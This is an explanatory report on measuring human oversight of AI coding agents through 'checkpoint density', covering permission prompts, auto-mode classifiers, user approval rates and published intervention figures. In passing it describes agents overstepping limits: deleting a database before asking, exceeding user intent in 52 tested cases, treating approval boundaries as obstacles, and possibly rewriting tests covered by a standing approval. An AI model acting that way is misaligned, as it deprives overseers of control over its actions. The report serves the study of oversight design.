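# Defining and measuring human checkpoint density in AI agent workflows

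## Agents, tool calls and the idea of checkpoint density

Checkpoint density measures human oversight of an AI agent by how often a person can see and change the agent's work, relative to how much work it does. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The tools let it run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. After each tool call, the agent takes in the result and picks its next step, until it finishes or something stops it. A person might approve every step, check occasionally, or see only the end product, and checkpoint density quantifies where a workflow falls in that range.

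Checkpoint density has no standard definition. Researchers and companies publish related measures under other names and in units that can't be converted into one another, so a workflow can look closely supervised by one measure and almost unsupervised by another.

### One short run

The AI company Anthropic makes a coding agent called Claude Code. The company's developer documentation includes a page, *How the agent loop works*, with a small sample run in which a programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The table follows that run, except that the agent first proposes a plan and must ask before it changes a file.

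| Step | What happens | Tool calls | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The programmer asks for the fix | 0 | no |
| 2 | The agent runs the tests; three fail | 1 | no |
| 3 | The agent reads auth.ts and its test file | 2 | no |
| 4 | The agent writes out a plan and stops to ask whether to go ahead | 0 | yes |
| 5 | After a yes, the agent asks permission to edit auth.ts | 0 | yes |
| 6 | The agent edits the file and reruns the tests; all pass | 2 | no |
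| 7 | The agent reports the finished change | 0 | yes |

Each use of a tool is a tool call, or action. This run has five: two test runs, two file reads and one edit.

Step 5 is a permission prompt. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) describes how these prompts work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the user an approval request and pauses the work until the user answers "allow" or "deny". In Chen's example, the user can also approve all later commands of the same kind, which removes an unknown number of future prompts with one click.

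A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops, whether because it finished, it asked something or a person interrupted it. The run above has two turns, one ending with the plan and one with the finished change. The permission prompt pauses the second turn without ending it. A session is a series of turns in one continuous piece of work, so both turns here belong to the same session.

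Anthropic uses the word "turn" in two ways. Its *Glossary* for Claude Code defines a turn as starting when the user sends a message and ending when the model finishes responding, with any number of tool calls in between. In the documentation of the sample run, a turn is a single round trip between the model and its tools. The original run, without the plan and the prompt, is therefore one turn by the glossary's definition and four by the other. Anyone who compares "actions per turn" across sources has to check which definition each one uses.

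Some agents start work without a message from a user. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes systems that sleep most of the time and wake when a timer fires or an outside event arrives. Defining a turn as starting with a user's message doesn't work for these systems, but defining it by when the agent starts and stops still does.

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts. It works on a delegated task in its own context window (the text a model has in view) and returns a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a subagent's tool calls stay out of the main conversation. If the agent in the table had handed its two file reads to a subagent, the main conversation would show one delegation call instead of two reads, for a total of four tool calls instead of five. Any density calculated from that conversation alone would rise, even though nobody had supervised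 the work more closely.

### Checkpoints, interventions and gaps

A checkpoint is an event at which a person sees some of the agent's work and can change what happens as a result. The request at step 1 is human input but not a checkpoint, because there is no work to see yet. If an agent deletes a database and then asks for approval, that isn't a checkpoint either, because the person can no longer prevent the deletion. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes an exchange that follows an irreversible act as notification rather than control.

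Steps 4 and 5 are blocking checkpoints, where the agent waits until the person decides. At step 7 the work is already done, though the programmer can still reject it, and it is debatable whether this step should carry the same weight as the other two. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes blocking review as a fixed sequence in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes. Measurement depends on the recording, because a programmer who watches the commands scroll past and sees nothing wrong leaves no trace in the log.

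Claude Code's documentation uses "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of files that a user can restore after a bad edit. These are not checkpoints in the sense used here, because they do not require anyone to look at anything. They also cannot undo what an agent has done to a remote database or a live website.

An intervention is a case where the person stops, corrects or redirects the agent. If the programmer approves the plan, allows the edit and accepts the result, the run has three checkpoints and no interventions. A low intervention count may mean that the agent did well or that nobody was paying attention. Some sources call any human input an intervention, which makes their counts higher.

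A gap is the amount of agent work between two successive checkpoints. Counting from the start of the run in the table, the gaps are three, zero and two tool calls.

### The formula and its three choices

In general form, checkpoint density is

$$D = \frac{\text{checkpoints}}{\text{agent work}}$$

The sample run has three checkpoints and five tool calls, so its density is 3/5, or 0.6 checkpoints per tool call. The mean gap is the inverse of the density, 5/3, or about 1.7 tool calls. This inverse relation holds exactly only if the run ends in a checkpoint. If the programmer ships the change without looking at it, the density falls to 2/5 and no checkpoint follows the last two tool calls.

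Three choices fix the value of D: which events enter the top, which unit enters the bottom, and how one averages over runs.

The numerator depends on what counts as a checkpoint. Counting only permission prompts gives 0.2 for the sample run. Adding the plan makes it 0.4, and adding the final report makes it 0.6. Product settings also change the figure. On August 14, 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced, the default for new sessions on several of its plans became a mode in which a classifier, a separate model, reviews each action in place of the user. This automated check is not a checkpoint because it allows or blocks an action without asking a person. Under that default, the prompt at step 5 would normally disappear, and the density would drop from 0.6 to 0.4 even though the agent did exactly the same work.

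Even after the events are defined, counts taken from logs can be wrong. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation group METR, warns that when one agent session starts another, the messages the model writes may look just like messages a person typed. Counting them as human would inflate the formula's numerator. A spot check of 100 such messages from METR's most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, so the problem may be small for now. Human inputs can also be undercounted. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation describes a way for a user to add instructions to a turn already under way without starting a new one. A researcher who equates turns with human inputs would miss these added instructions.

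The bottom can hold tool calls, turns, minutes, sessions or only the risky operations, and here the choice can reverse a ranking. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, uses the example of an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. Suppose it makes ten tool calls in those 23 days, with the manager's approval as the only checkpoint. Compare a coding agent that makes 100 tool calls in an hour and also has one checkpoint. Per tool call, the stock agent has ten times the density of the coding agent. Per hour on the clock, the coding agent has more than 500 times the density of the stock agent. Both statements are correct. (The call counts are invented. The waiting times are Prakash's.)

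The averaging method can matter just as much. Suppose the sample run, with three checkpoints in five tool calls, is combined with a long run that has one checkpoint in 995 tool calls. The average of the two densities is about 0.30, but dividing all checkpoints by all tool calls gives a pooled density of 4/1000, or 0.004. The average describes the typical run. Because long runs contain most of the actions, the pooled figure is the better measure of how much of what agents do happens close to a human checkpoint.

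### Relatives in published work

Research on how people actually supervise agents is young. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of the literature on overseeing AI is either controlled studies, mostly of artificial checking tasks, or conceptual frameworks, with little observation of real use. Unsurprisingly, nobody has settled on a unit for measuring oversight.

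Existing studies report related measures instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports turn duration, the time from when the agent starts working until it stops, which is roughly a gap, as defined above, measured in clock time. It also reports interventions per session, a ratio similar in form to D but with interventions rather than checkpoints in the numerator. jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy* also measures turn duration but defines a turn as a sequence of interactions bounded by human input, so whether a click on "allow" ends a turn depends on whether it counts as input.

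In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners how many steps their systems run before a person intervenes, which is a gap counted in actions. They ran the 47-question survey between July and October 2025 and kept the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Such a survey reaches many industries, but it relies on what builders report rather than on logs. The sample is also not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through agent-related events, courses and professional networks.

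### Why the distance between checkpoints matters

Errors in a long run tend to spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes, among other patterns, contamination, where an agent keeps a wrong state and reuses it, from a cascade, where one error influences several later events. If the agent in the sample run misreads what one of the tests is for, it bases its plan on the misreading and its edit on the plan, and the passing tests then look like confirmation. A programmer who notices the mistake at step 4 can correct it with a sentence, but one who notices after the code has gone live has to find the fault, undo it and repair whatever depended on it.

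If a gap between checkpoints is g tool calls long and an error is equally likely at each call, then on average (g − 1)/2 further calls run before a person could intervene. That is one call for a gap of three, and 497 for a gap of 995. This is the best case, since it assumes that the person notices the error at the next checkpoint.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to judge an agent's actions while it runs, because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors and some of the damage is hard or impossible to reverse. Testing before release is not enough either, since nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. This is a good argument for having some checkpoints during a run, but it does not settle how many there should be or where to put them.

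The question has become more pressing because runs have become longer. In Anthropic's customer account *Working at the frontier*, Alberti of the software company Cognition describes telling an agent at bedtime to keep going and waking up to find that it had worked for eight hours straight. By this account, the gap between human checkpoints was the whole night, since the only person mentioned was asleep. This is one anecdote on the seller's own website, and it reports that the agent made real progress.

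### The design of Anthropic's February 2026 study

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* draws on two sources of data, and they allow very different things.

One is Claude Code, which Anthropic runs itself, so its researchers could link requests together and follow a piece of work from start to finish. They could time each turn and see whether the agent or the user had ended it, and whether the user had switched off manual approval. To find out why work stops, they sampled 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and had Claude group the reasons. Whole sessions can, in principle, supply both the numerator and the denominator of the density formula. But the data cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

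The other source is Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. It covers thousands of customers, but the requests arrive separately and Anthropic cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same session. The researchers therefore took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude judge each one from the standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. Claude scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and estimated how complex the task was and whether a human was involved.

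Data of this second kind can be used to calculate a share, such as the fraction of actions with a person somewhere in the loop, but not the gap between checkpoints, because the sample doesn't preserve the order of actions. They also give busier agents more weight. An agent that needs 1,000 tool calls for a job appears a hundred times as often as one that needs ten, so the percentages describe actions, not deployments.

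Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they validated Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. These bounds cover only involvement that is visible in a tool call's context. If a customer's staff read every draft before it goes out, the API traffic may show no sign of their review, and the true figure could be higher.

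The data cover late 2025 to early 2026, when users had to approve each Claude Code action by default. A follow-up by Anthropic extends the period to April 2026 and includes about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. Both data sets predate the August 2026 change that moved most of those approvals from users to a classifier.

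## What counts as a human checkpoint

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a four-step loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk in what it is doing, decides how to respond, and intervenes if necessary. The person can decide not to intervene, so someone who approves an agent's action has completed the first three steps, even though the agent carries on as before.

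The table compares seven points where people can enter this loop. The answers describe typical behavior, mostly that of Claude Code, and settings can change many of them.

| Form | What the person sees | Does the agent wait? | Can the person still prevent the action? | What one decision governs | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Proposed steps | Yes | Yes | Every action under the plan | No edits begin |
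| Permission prompt | One command or file change | Yes | Yes | One action, or all later matches after "don't ask again" | The action does not run |
| Diff review | The lines that changed | Usually not; the turn is over | The merge, but not the edits | All edits in the change | The change stays unmerged, if merging needs approval |
| Milestone sign-off | A report on a finished stage | Yes | The next stage only | The whole next stage | The next stage does not start |
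| Log inspection | A record of past actions | No | Not the recorded ones | Nothing, unless the reader changes a rule or stops the run | Nothing; an unread log looks like a read one |
| Clarifying question | A choice, or a gap in the request | Yes, unless a timeout is on | Yes, on the point in question | All later work that depends on the answer | The agent waits, or takes a preset answer |
| Interruption | Work in progress | No | Only what has not run yet | The rest of the turn | Agreement, inattention or absence |

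### How the seven forms differ

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, but it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. Anthropic's documentation of permission modes lists three answers to a plan: approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning. The choice between the first two also determines how many checkpoints follow, since auto mode may lead to no further prompts while reviewing each edit leads to a prompt for every one.

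A permission prompt covers much less. The example in Anthropic's permissions documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a choice between yes, no and broader forms of yes. A plain "no" ends the turn, but if the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as a reason and keeps working. Both are interventions, but a researcher who looks only for interrupted turns will miss the second.

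The text in an approval prompt isn't always enough to judge the action. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command like "python script.py" may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the file. They built the automated reviewer for the coding tool Cursor so that it can open the file before deciding. A person can also open the file, but that takes more work than clicking a button.

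Diff review means reading the changed lines before they are merged into the main version of the code. It suits long unattended runs. At the robotics company Nuro, according to Anthropic, agents work overnight and return finished changes for people to review by morning. How well this review works as a barrier depends on what the agent may do without it. By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request (a proposed change) that no human has approved. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode allows pushes to any branch of the working repository, including the default branch. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* listed pushing directly to the main branch as a blocked action. Under the current rules, a change can reach the main branch before anyone has read it, unless the repository's own protections or a user's rule prevent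 that.

Milestone sign-off divides a long job into stages, as when the manager approves a price before the stock-ordering agent places its order. A Claude Code user can get something similar by telling the agent to wait for a review before deploying. In auto mode, the classifier then blocks deployment until the user lifts the condition, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the condition from the conversation each time, and the software doesn't store it as a rule, so it can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

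Log inspection mostly serves a different purpose from a checkpoint. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers review many cases over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. Reading a log after a run has ended may well prevent later mistakes, but it doesn't count as a checkpoint in that run.

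The remaining two forms are clarifying questions, where the agent stops itself, and interruptions, where a person stops it. After a clarifying question, a product setting determines whether the agent continues without an answer. In a July 2026 release, Anthropic changed Claude Code's question dialogs so that they no longer continue automatically by default, though users can still switch on a timeout. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* gives the example of a dialog that continues with the currently selected option after five idle minutes. To interrupt, a person has to notice a problem and act while the agent keeps working. Silence is hardest to interpret in this case because the log doesn't show whether anyone was watching.

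### A test for counting

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for the loop to work. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available, that the overseer notices it, and that the overseer interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer is able to act, with the necessary authority and skill, and that a suitable action is feasible in the situation. For counting, these reduce to three conditions:

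1. A person saw some of the agent's work.
2. The person could judge it from what they saw and knew.
3. The person could still change the outcome.

The second condition is worded "could judge" because no log records whether someone did. If a user approves a readable command without reading it, that still counts as a checkpoint, though a poor one. The catch rate measures how many bad actions such checkpoints stop, and it can be low. In a controlled experiment by Anthropic, most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

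Several common events look like checkpoints and fail the test wholly or in part.

**A "don't ask again" click** counts as one checkpoint, since the user saw a command and could have refused it. Later commands that match the saved rule don't count, because nobody sees them, even though the user arguably approved them as a class. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, but the user still approves only a pattern of text. "npm test" runs whatever the project's tests contain at that moment, and the agent may have rewritten them since the click. For a shell command, the rule also carries over to future sessions in the same repository, so a single click can remove prompts for months.

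This isn't always easy to apply to logs. Claude Code records a source for each permission decision, but the labels depend on how the software runs, according to Anthropic's monitoring documentation. When a user clicks to permanently approve a command in the interactive command-line program, the log labels the click as a permanent user approval and later matches as configuration. In sessions run through the developer kit or without a user interface, later matches also carry the user label. If the command runs 40 more times after the click, the interactive log shows one human decision and the other log shows 41.

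**A standing allow-rule** affects where checkpoints occur but does not count as one. The user writes it in a settings file before the session, without having seen any of the agent's work, so it fails the first condition.

**An unread log** also fails the first condition, since information can be available without anyone noticing it. If someone reads the log while the agent is running and can stop it, that reading is a checkpoint for the agent's remaining actions.

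A prompt answered by an automated check is not a human checkpoint. In Codex, the agent can send its approval request to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* accurately calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Counting approval requests is therefore unreliable, because the agent still makes a request, pauses and gets an answer even when no person is involved. If the reviewer refuses and the main agent then asks the user, that question is a checkpoint. A question that times out and is answered automatically is not, because no person answers it.

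**A notice after an irreversible action** fails the third condition, as does a request to approve the deletion of a database that is already gone. The exception is a notice about one action in a series. If an agent is sending 500 emails and reports the first one, a person can still stop the other 499, provided the agent sends them slowly enough for someone to react.

### A strict count and a broad count

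Two careful people could apply the test and get different totals. Some events pass it more clearly than others, so reporting two figures is better than arguing about one.

The strict count includes only events where the agent waits for a person to respond to work or a choice they can see, before it takes effect. *Agent-Native Applications* defines a checkpoint slightly more broadly, as a point where execution pauses for human permission, clarification or other input. That would include a request for a missing password, which gives the person no work to judge.

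The broad count adds events where the agent doesn't wait but a person demonstrably looked in time to change something, mainly interruptions and diff reviews. If a repository requires human approval for every merge, the merge has to wait for the diff review, so the review belongs in the strict count too.

By these definitions, the run in auth.ts had a strict density of 0.4 checkpoints per tool call and a broad density of 0.6. The difference grows when automated approvals enter the log. Take an invented afternoon of 60 tool calls, in a repository that does not require approval to merge:

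| Event | Strict | Broad | Every logged approval or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves a plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The user clicks "don't ask again" for the tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The tests run 12 more times under that rule | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| An automated check approves 20 commands | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The user chooses between two designs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The user interrupts once | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The user reads the diff at the end | 0 | 1 | 0 |
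| Total | 3 | 5 | 35 |
| Per tool call | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

The last column gives the count a simple script might produce from a log that labels rule matches as user decisions. This count is more than eleven times the strict count, and it excludes both events that only the broad count includes.

Both counts are inexact. The broad one leaves out people who watched and saw no reason to act, and both include clicks made without thought.

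### How often people approve and reject

Permission prompts and plan reviews are both blocking checkpoints, but users reject them at very different rates. In usage data that Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A plan was thus 13 times as likely to be rejected as a permission prompt.

Anthropic says that approving prompts becomes a habit and that people look harder at a plan. This is plausible, since a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. But the two rates don't measure attention directly. Most commands are routine, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. A plan is a draft, and the option to reject it is "No, keep planning", so many of the 39% may be requests for revision rather than cases where the user caught something harmful. People who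 ask for a plan may also be the ones who intend to read it.

The rates are also a poor guide to which form produces more interventions in total. At these average rates, a session with 50 prompts and one plan would produce 1.5 rejected commands and 0.39 rejected plans.

Another problem is that the 97% covers only the prompts that still appear. Many users have arranged not to see them:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. This share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
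- 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

These figures can't be added together because the first two count users and the third counts sessions. The 62% also includes both users who tried the bypass mode once and those who always use it.

Some of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a programming language interpreter, such as Python, to run any code. An interpreter can delete files or send data just as a shell can, so Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent. If both percentages refer to all active users, as their sum suggests, then almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets nearly any action run without approval, even though their setting is called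 "manual approval".

Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode gives an earlier approval rate of 93% for prompts. The rise to 97% doesn't establish that users grew more careless, because both the users and the models changed, and the models may now propose fewer commands worth refusing. Carelessness is still a possible explanation, since if users had merely exempted their most routine commands, the remaining prompts should have been riskier and the approval rate should have fallen.

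### What auto mode removes and what it keeps

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away under the original default, which asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a sequence of automated decisions.

The software checks the user's own rules first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule still raises a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run. Next, the software approves actions that only read, along with most edits to files in the working directory. In its design account, Anthropic reasons that a person can review those edits later through version control. This step therefore replaces a permission prompt with a possible diff review. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

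The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model re-examines the action with reasoning before deciding. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also lets more bad actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

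The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing its way past the check, and leaving out the results keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier also loses some useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

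When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue without involving the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, as in a session without a user interface, the agent skips the action and keeps working.

Making auto mode the default removes most permission prompts but leaves other human checkpoints in place, including plans, ask rules, diff reviews and the prompts after repeated blocks. It does weaken one checkpoint, clarifying questions, because it also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask them. A before-and-after comparison should therefore show fewer questions as well as fewer prompts.

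Switching to auto mode adds a check for some users because it suspends allow-rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Before the switch, no person or classifier reviewed Python commands for a user with a blanket rule allowing them. Now a classifier does. The strict checkpoint count for those commands stays at zero. Checkpoint density doesn't measure the added scrutiny, so any report needs a separate line for automated checks.

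Anthropic has also extended the change beyond the plans it switched in August. Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations using Anthropic's configuration for health data. Competitors have built similar systems. In Codex, OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions because the main agent, under pressure to finish the task, may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the reviewer approves around 99% of the small fraction of actions that reach it.

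Cursor has made its reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption, meaning that the software interrupts the user. Anthropic's interruption rate instead measures how often users interrupt the agent.

### From approving to interrupting

Before auto mode existed, experienced users were already replacing approval of individual actions with interruptions. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

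Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, measuring oversight by the number of approvals overstates how much is lost as approvals fall.

A rough calculation supports part of that. Suppose that a turn with manual approval raises n prompts on average and that users reject 3% of them. If full auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, prompts per turn fall from 0.8n to 0.6n, which is a quarter fewer checkpoints. The loss in rejections is 0.2 × 0.03 × n, or 0.006n per turn. Interruptions rise by 0.04 per turn. Unless n is above about seven, then, interventions go up with experience while checkpoints go down. Most turns are short, so the average is probably lower than seven, though a few long turns could pull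 it up. (The 3% comes from later data on users of all levels, and the calculation assumes that all sessions have the same number of turns.)

Not every interruption is a correction, however. These were the most common reasons for stops and interruptions in Anthropic's sample:

| Why the agent stops itself | Share | Why people interrupt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
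| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supply context or corrections. Experienced users interrupt in 9% of turns, so if that share also holds for them, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Of the agent's own reasons for stopping, 46% are to offer a choice or ask for approval, which gives a person a decision to make about the work. When the agent requests credentials, it also waits for a person but gives them nothing to assess.

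The agent's questions matter more on harder tasks. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

Anthropic also raises a rival explanation for the whole pattern. Manual approval was the default when the data were collected, so new users approved each action because the product required it. The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect users finding a setting they would have preferred from the start, rather than growing trust. More interruptions could also reflect harder tasks, which need more human input however the user oversees the agent.

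Selection could also contribute. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may already have differed from other users on their first day.

The August change shows the influence of defaults. New users now start in auto mode, so if that mode counted as auto-approval, the same chart drawn today would start high for everyone, and a researcher could mistake the changed setting for a sudden rise in trust. A researcher could separate the effect of experience from that of the default by randomly assigning new users to manual or auto mode and following both groups for several hundred sessions.

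## Counting actions between human inputs

Two ratios describe how much an agent does between human inputs:

$$\text{actions per checkpoint} = \frac{A}{C} \qquad\qquad \text{actions per intervention} = \frac{A}{I}$$

A is the number of tool calls that ran, C the number of checkpoints and I the number of interventions. Actions per checkpoint (A/C) is the mean gap between checkpoints and measures how far the agent gets before a person has a chance to change something, while actions per intervention (A/I) measures how far it gets before a person actually does.

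Actions per intervention far exceeds actions per checkpoint when people approve nearly everything. If every checkpoint is a permission prompt and users reject a share r of them, actions per intervention equals actions per checkpoint divided by r. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which makes actions per intervention about 33 times as large. At that rate, an agent that asks permission at every fifth action has 5 actions per checkpoint and about 167 per intervention. Users reject 39% of plans, so the ratio for plans is only 2.6. A figure of 167 actions per intervention can give the impression that nobody looks at the agent for that long, but actions per checkpoint counts even reflexive approvals as oversight.

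The ratios can also rank two sessions in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | User approves commands one by one | User lets the agent run and interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 200 | 200 |
| Checkpoints | 40 | 4 |
| Interventions | 1 | 3 |
| Actions per checkpoint | 5 | 50 |
| Actions per intervention | 200 | 67 |

The user on the right changes the work three times as often as the user on the left, despite having a tenth as many chances to do so.

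Actions per intervention is undefined for a run without interventions, such as the one in auth.ts. The right figure to report is total actions divided by total interventions across all runs, because leaving out the runs without interventions makes the result too low. Suppose ten runs have 100 tool calls each, and a person intervenes twice in one run and never in the other nine. The ten runs together give 500 actions per intervention, while the one run with interventions gives 50.

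### Computing the ratios from a log

Claude Code can export records detailed enough for most of this. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, each user message opens a record containing the tool calls it leads to. Each tool call has one sub-record for the time spent waiting on a permission decision and another for the execution. A researcher can get A by counting the executions, including those by subagents, which are recorded inside the tool call that started the subagent.

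Permission decisions appear as separate events marked "accept" or "reject". Anthropic lists six possible sources: the configuration, a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point), and four kinds of user decision (permanent approval, temporary approval, rejection and abort). C is the number of user decisions, excluding rule matches that some sessions label as user approvals, plus the number of plans reviewed and questions answered. The events also have sequence numbers, so a researcher can calculate every gap in a session as well as the mean.

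I is harder to count. Rejections, aborts and interruptions are easy to find, but many corrections arrive as ordinary messages. "No, use the other database" is an intervention and "now add a login page" is new work, yet both appear in the log as user prompts. Claude Code also leaves prompt text out of these records by default, so a company that doesn't turn on text logging will either miss these corrections or have to count every message as a correction.

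### The published figures

Companies have published several figures that resemble these ratios, though none matches either. Most come from Anthropic, whose studies include one of its own staff (Anthropic, 2025) and one of its customers (*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, 2026). Another comes from the finance software firm Zafin, where Daya, Dunlap and colleagues examined the company's own agent platform in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026).

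| Figure | Kind of number | Counted per | Whose work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of consecutive tool calls: 9.8, then 21.2 | Mean of maxima | Transcript | Anthropic staff, February and August 2025 |
| Human turns: 6.2, then 4.1 | Mean | Transcript | The same |
| Interventions: 5.4, then 3.3 | Mean | Session | Anthropic staff, August to December 2025 |
| Human involvement: 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones | Share | Tool call | API customers, late 2025 to early 2026 |
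| Actions: about 10 | Mean | Typed prompt | Claude Code users, October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Interventions: 2.9 | Mean (the median is 2) | Feature request | Zafin, 49 requests |

For the first row, Anthropic analyzed 200,000 internal transcripts, found the longest unbroken run of tool calls in each and averaged those lengths. Anthropic summarizes the result as the agent now handling around 20 actions before it needs human input, which makes a maximum sound like a typical gap. A transcript with gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 21 tool calls between human inputs has a maximum of 21 but a mean of 6.75. Average task complexity, which Claude rated from 1 to 5, also rose from 3.2 to 3.8 between the two months, and harder tasks may need longer runs regardless of who is supervising.

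The second and third rows are not directly comparable, so together they don't show that human input fell from 6.2 to 3.3 over 2025. The two series overlap in August, when staff averaged 4.1 human turns per transcript and 5.4 interventions per session. If an intervention were one kind of human turn, there couldn't be more interventions than turns. Either the intervention count includes something else, such as clicks, or the sessions and transcripts differ.

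The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session also doesn't show how actions per intervention changed, because Anthropic reports the figures without the number of tool calls per session. If that number doubled over those months, actions per intervention more than tripled, but if it halved, they fell by about a fifth.

In the API figures, the simplest tasks include editing a line of code, and the complex ones include writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, may bring more of the complex tasks. Both percentages are upper bounds on human involvement, so at least 13% of calls on the simplest tasks and 33% on complex ones ran with no person visibly involved. The 20-point difference is less certain, because Claude may misjudge human involvement more often for one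 kind of task than the other. Someone who last spoke 50 calls earlier may still count as involved, so the label doesn't show that anyone checked the call.

Actions per typed prompt comes closest to a mean gap, but it excludes permission clicks. If a user approves five commands between two messages, the measure omits five checkpoints. The average also obscures a long tail of sessions. About 2% of sessions average more than 100 actions per prompt, and about 1 in 2,300 average more than 500.

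At Zafin, Daya and colleagues counted an intervention whenever a person had to steer, correct or guide the workflow. They found a mean of 3.0 interventions per request across 30 requests for a complex pricing system, and 2.6 across 19 requests for a simpler, interface-heavy application used to negotiate deals. The simpler application needed more workflow cycles per request (9.4 versus 6.7), so it had about 3.6 cycles per intervention, compared with 2.2 for the pricing system. These ratios only roughly approximate actions per intervention, because the cycles include human ones and each can contain any number of tool calls.

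A request at Zafin runs from design to production and could span many coding sessions, so Zafin's 2.9 may not be comparable to the 3.3 at Anthropic, although the numbers are close. The Zafin study is also small, and Zafin's employees evaluated their own product while it was still changing.

### Fifty deletions or one script

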